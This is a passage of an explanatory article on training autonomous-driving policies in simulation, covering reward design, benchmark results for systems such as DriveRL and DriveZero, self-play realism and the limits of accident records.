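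The penalty h is −1 for a collision and starts at −2 for leaving the road, with an adjustment for speed. Either event ends the run and sets d to 1, which removes the rest of the formula. Reaching a goal earns a one-time bonus g of 0.5. The six scores q run from 0 to 1 and cover crossing lane lines, keeping to the centre of the lane, distance from the kerb, comfort, time to a possible collision, and speeding. The formula multiplies them, so one low score keeps the product low even if the other five are high. A run lasts 110 steps, so perfect driving earns 1 plus the bonus.

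On nuPlan, DriveRL averaged 93.01 over six tests: three sets of scenarios, each run with and without reactive traffic. Before each action, an optional search samples up to 64 alternatives, simulates one second of each, and switches if one looks clearly better. With the search, the average was 93.57. Both versions beat a replay of the human driver's recorded path in all six tests.

That comparison is unfair to the human in the tests where other cars react, because the replayed driver can't respond to them. The replay averages only 75 there. When traffic follows its recorded movements, the replay averages 91.2 and DriveRL averages 93.2 without the search. That lead is real but modest, and the human driver wasn't trying to score well on this metric.

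### A careful expert once more

The student, also called DriveZero, takes only camera images as input. It learns by imitating paths that the teacher would have driven in each logged scene, and never practises in a simulator itself. On NAVSIM, a student trained only on the teacher's paths scored slightly lower than one trained on human paths, 93.6 against 93.9. The score rose to 94.4 when the researchers added paths that the teacher produced for different goals in the same scene. A log can't supply those extra paths, because it records only the one path the human driver took.

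With additional simulated scenes, the student scored 95.3 on NAVSIM, just above the human driver. The parts of the score show where the lead came from:

| Measure | Human driver | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding collisions | 100 | 99.2 |
| Staying on the road | 100 | 99.4 |
| Time to collision | 100 | 97.3 |
| Progress | 87.5 | 92.5 |
| Total | 94.8 | 95.3 |

The student did better on progress but worse on every safety measure in the table. *DriveZero* shows scenes in which the human hesitates or stays stopped on an apparently clear road while the student drives on. The human may have just been slow or may have noticed something that the log doesn't contain, and the benchmark would deduct points in either case.

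On HUGSIM, where the student's own driving determines its next input, the student completed an average of 54.5% of each route. Its overall score was 46.6, compared with 38.5 for the best earlier system.

### Penalties that somebody has to think of

In these systems, the reasons for caution come from the people who write the reward. Xiaomi's reward has no term for red lights. When the researchers added one in a separate experiment, the policy ran fewer red lights where the human had stopped, with the rate falling from 3.88% to 2.03%. All six nuPlan scores also fell, by 1.2 to 3.1 points, because the benchmark doesn't count red lights either, so an engineer using only the benchmark would have removed the term.

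A careful driver's log contains thousands of stops at red lights, so a model trained to imitate the log would at least have had examples to copy. Practice in simulation shows a model consequences that are missing from the log, but it can also lead the model to drop precautions that the driver took, such as these stops.

The size of a penalty matters as much as its presence. Suppose a car can reach its goal only by crossing a junction, with a probability p of an immediate crash. If it waits in its lane, it presumably satisfies all six quality scores and earns 1 over the run. A successful crossing earns 1.5, and a crash costs 1. Leaving aside the discount on later rewards, crossing pays if

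$$1.5\,(1-p)-p > 1$$

or whenever p is below 20%. No sensible driver would take that chance. The sum leaves out the points the car loses for near misses, and a real policy can usually wait for a gap and still collect the bonus, so DriveRL rarely has to make this choice. But to bring the limit down to 0.1%, the penalty would have to be about 500. A beginner that crashes constantly might then learn only to stay parked.

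Developers mostly adjust such numbers by trial and error. An NVIDIA guide to training its Alpamayo driving model in simulation starts with a weight of −5 for leaving the road and −0.01 for distance from the human's path. NVIDIA advises adding terms for the failures that developers then see in the simulated videos. Developers can do this only for failures that appear in the simulator and that they recognise.

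Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes two further safeguards. A separate AI system, the Critic, looks for bad driving both on the road and in simulation, so that the driving system doesn't evaluate itself. Another system, in the car, checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic law and can block it. These limits are fixed, so they don't depend on how well a penalty was balanced against a bonus.

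### Traffic that behaves like people

A policy that practises in simulation learns the consequences that the simulator produces, which may differ from real ones. The simplest simulators replay recorded traffic, which does not react to the policy. If the policy has left the recorded path, a car that enters the scene at its recorded time may appear on top of the policy's car. DriveRL's simulator therefore adds such a car only if the policy is within five metres of where the human was.

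In self-play, the other cars respond to the policy, but they are driven by copies of it. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* tested self-play policies against copies of themselves and against IDM, the simple rule-based driver from nuPlan. The policies caused more collisions when driving among IDM cars, and up to 100 billion steps of training did not close the gap. A more detailed reward, with terms for comfort and lane position, widened it. Rowe (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, found that performance kept improving in proportion to the amount of self-play. The two findings are compatible, since a policy can keep improving without becoming equally good at driving among unfamiliar drivers.

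One answer is to vary the reward, as GIGAFLOW does. *SHRED* (2026) objects that all of GIGAFLOW's road users still share the same basic dynamics and choose their goals in the same way, so it gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians their own dynamics and ways of choosing goals. Other researchers combine self-play with logs of human driving. HR-PPO and SPACeR, both listed in *SHRED*, keep self-play close to a policy cloned from human drivers. *DriveZero* cites similar work in which a small amount of human data steered self-play towards human conventions. It makes sense to use human data for conventions and self-play for failures, because logs of careful driving show how people normally behave but contain little about what happens when they don't.

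Benchmarks may not reveal a lack of realism. Xiaomi found that self-play made little difference on nuPlan, where the reactive cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), but chose it for the version of DriveRL that it has put in a small fleet of real cars. In another comparison, the self-play policy scored 93.1 without the sudden braking and two other artificial disturbances, and 92.3 with them. Practice with those disturbances may still help on real roads, where drivers sometimes brake without warning. Xiaomi has demonstrated the system in dense city traffic but gives no accident or takeover rates.

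Waymo runs tens of billions of miles in simulation but still maintains that nothing replaces miles with no human in the car, because simulations and human supervisors can both remove difficulties that the system needs to face. Waymo has an interest in that conclusion, having driven more than 200 million such miles, but it also has unusually good evidence, since it can compare its simulations with what its cars later encountered.

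### Where the failures come from

Simulated failures hurt nobody and take fairly little computing time. GIGAFLOW and DriveRL each used about 2,000 hours of GPU time, although this excludes the work of building the simulators. Roads and vehicles are comparatively easy to simulate because the physics is well understood and a crash is easy to recognise. Hospitals have no comparable model of how a patient with several illnesses responds to the wrong drug, and a policy trained in a poor model would learn that model's mistakes.

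Where there is no good simulator, archives of accident records are the main alternative. Causing accidents to collect data is hard to justify, but using records of past accidents adds no new physical harm. The people in those records may still not want a company to train on footage of a traumatic event in their lives. The records are also a skewed sample, since accidents happen most often when somebody is careless, tired or unlucky. The best operator in a plant may always have avoided a hazard that nobody else has survived, reported or noticed, in which case the archive has no example of it to label.
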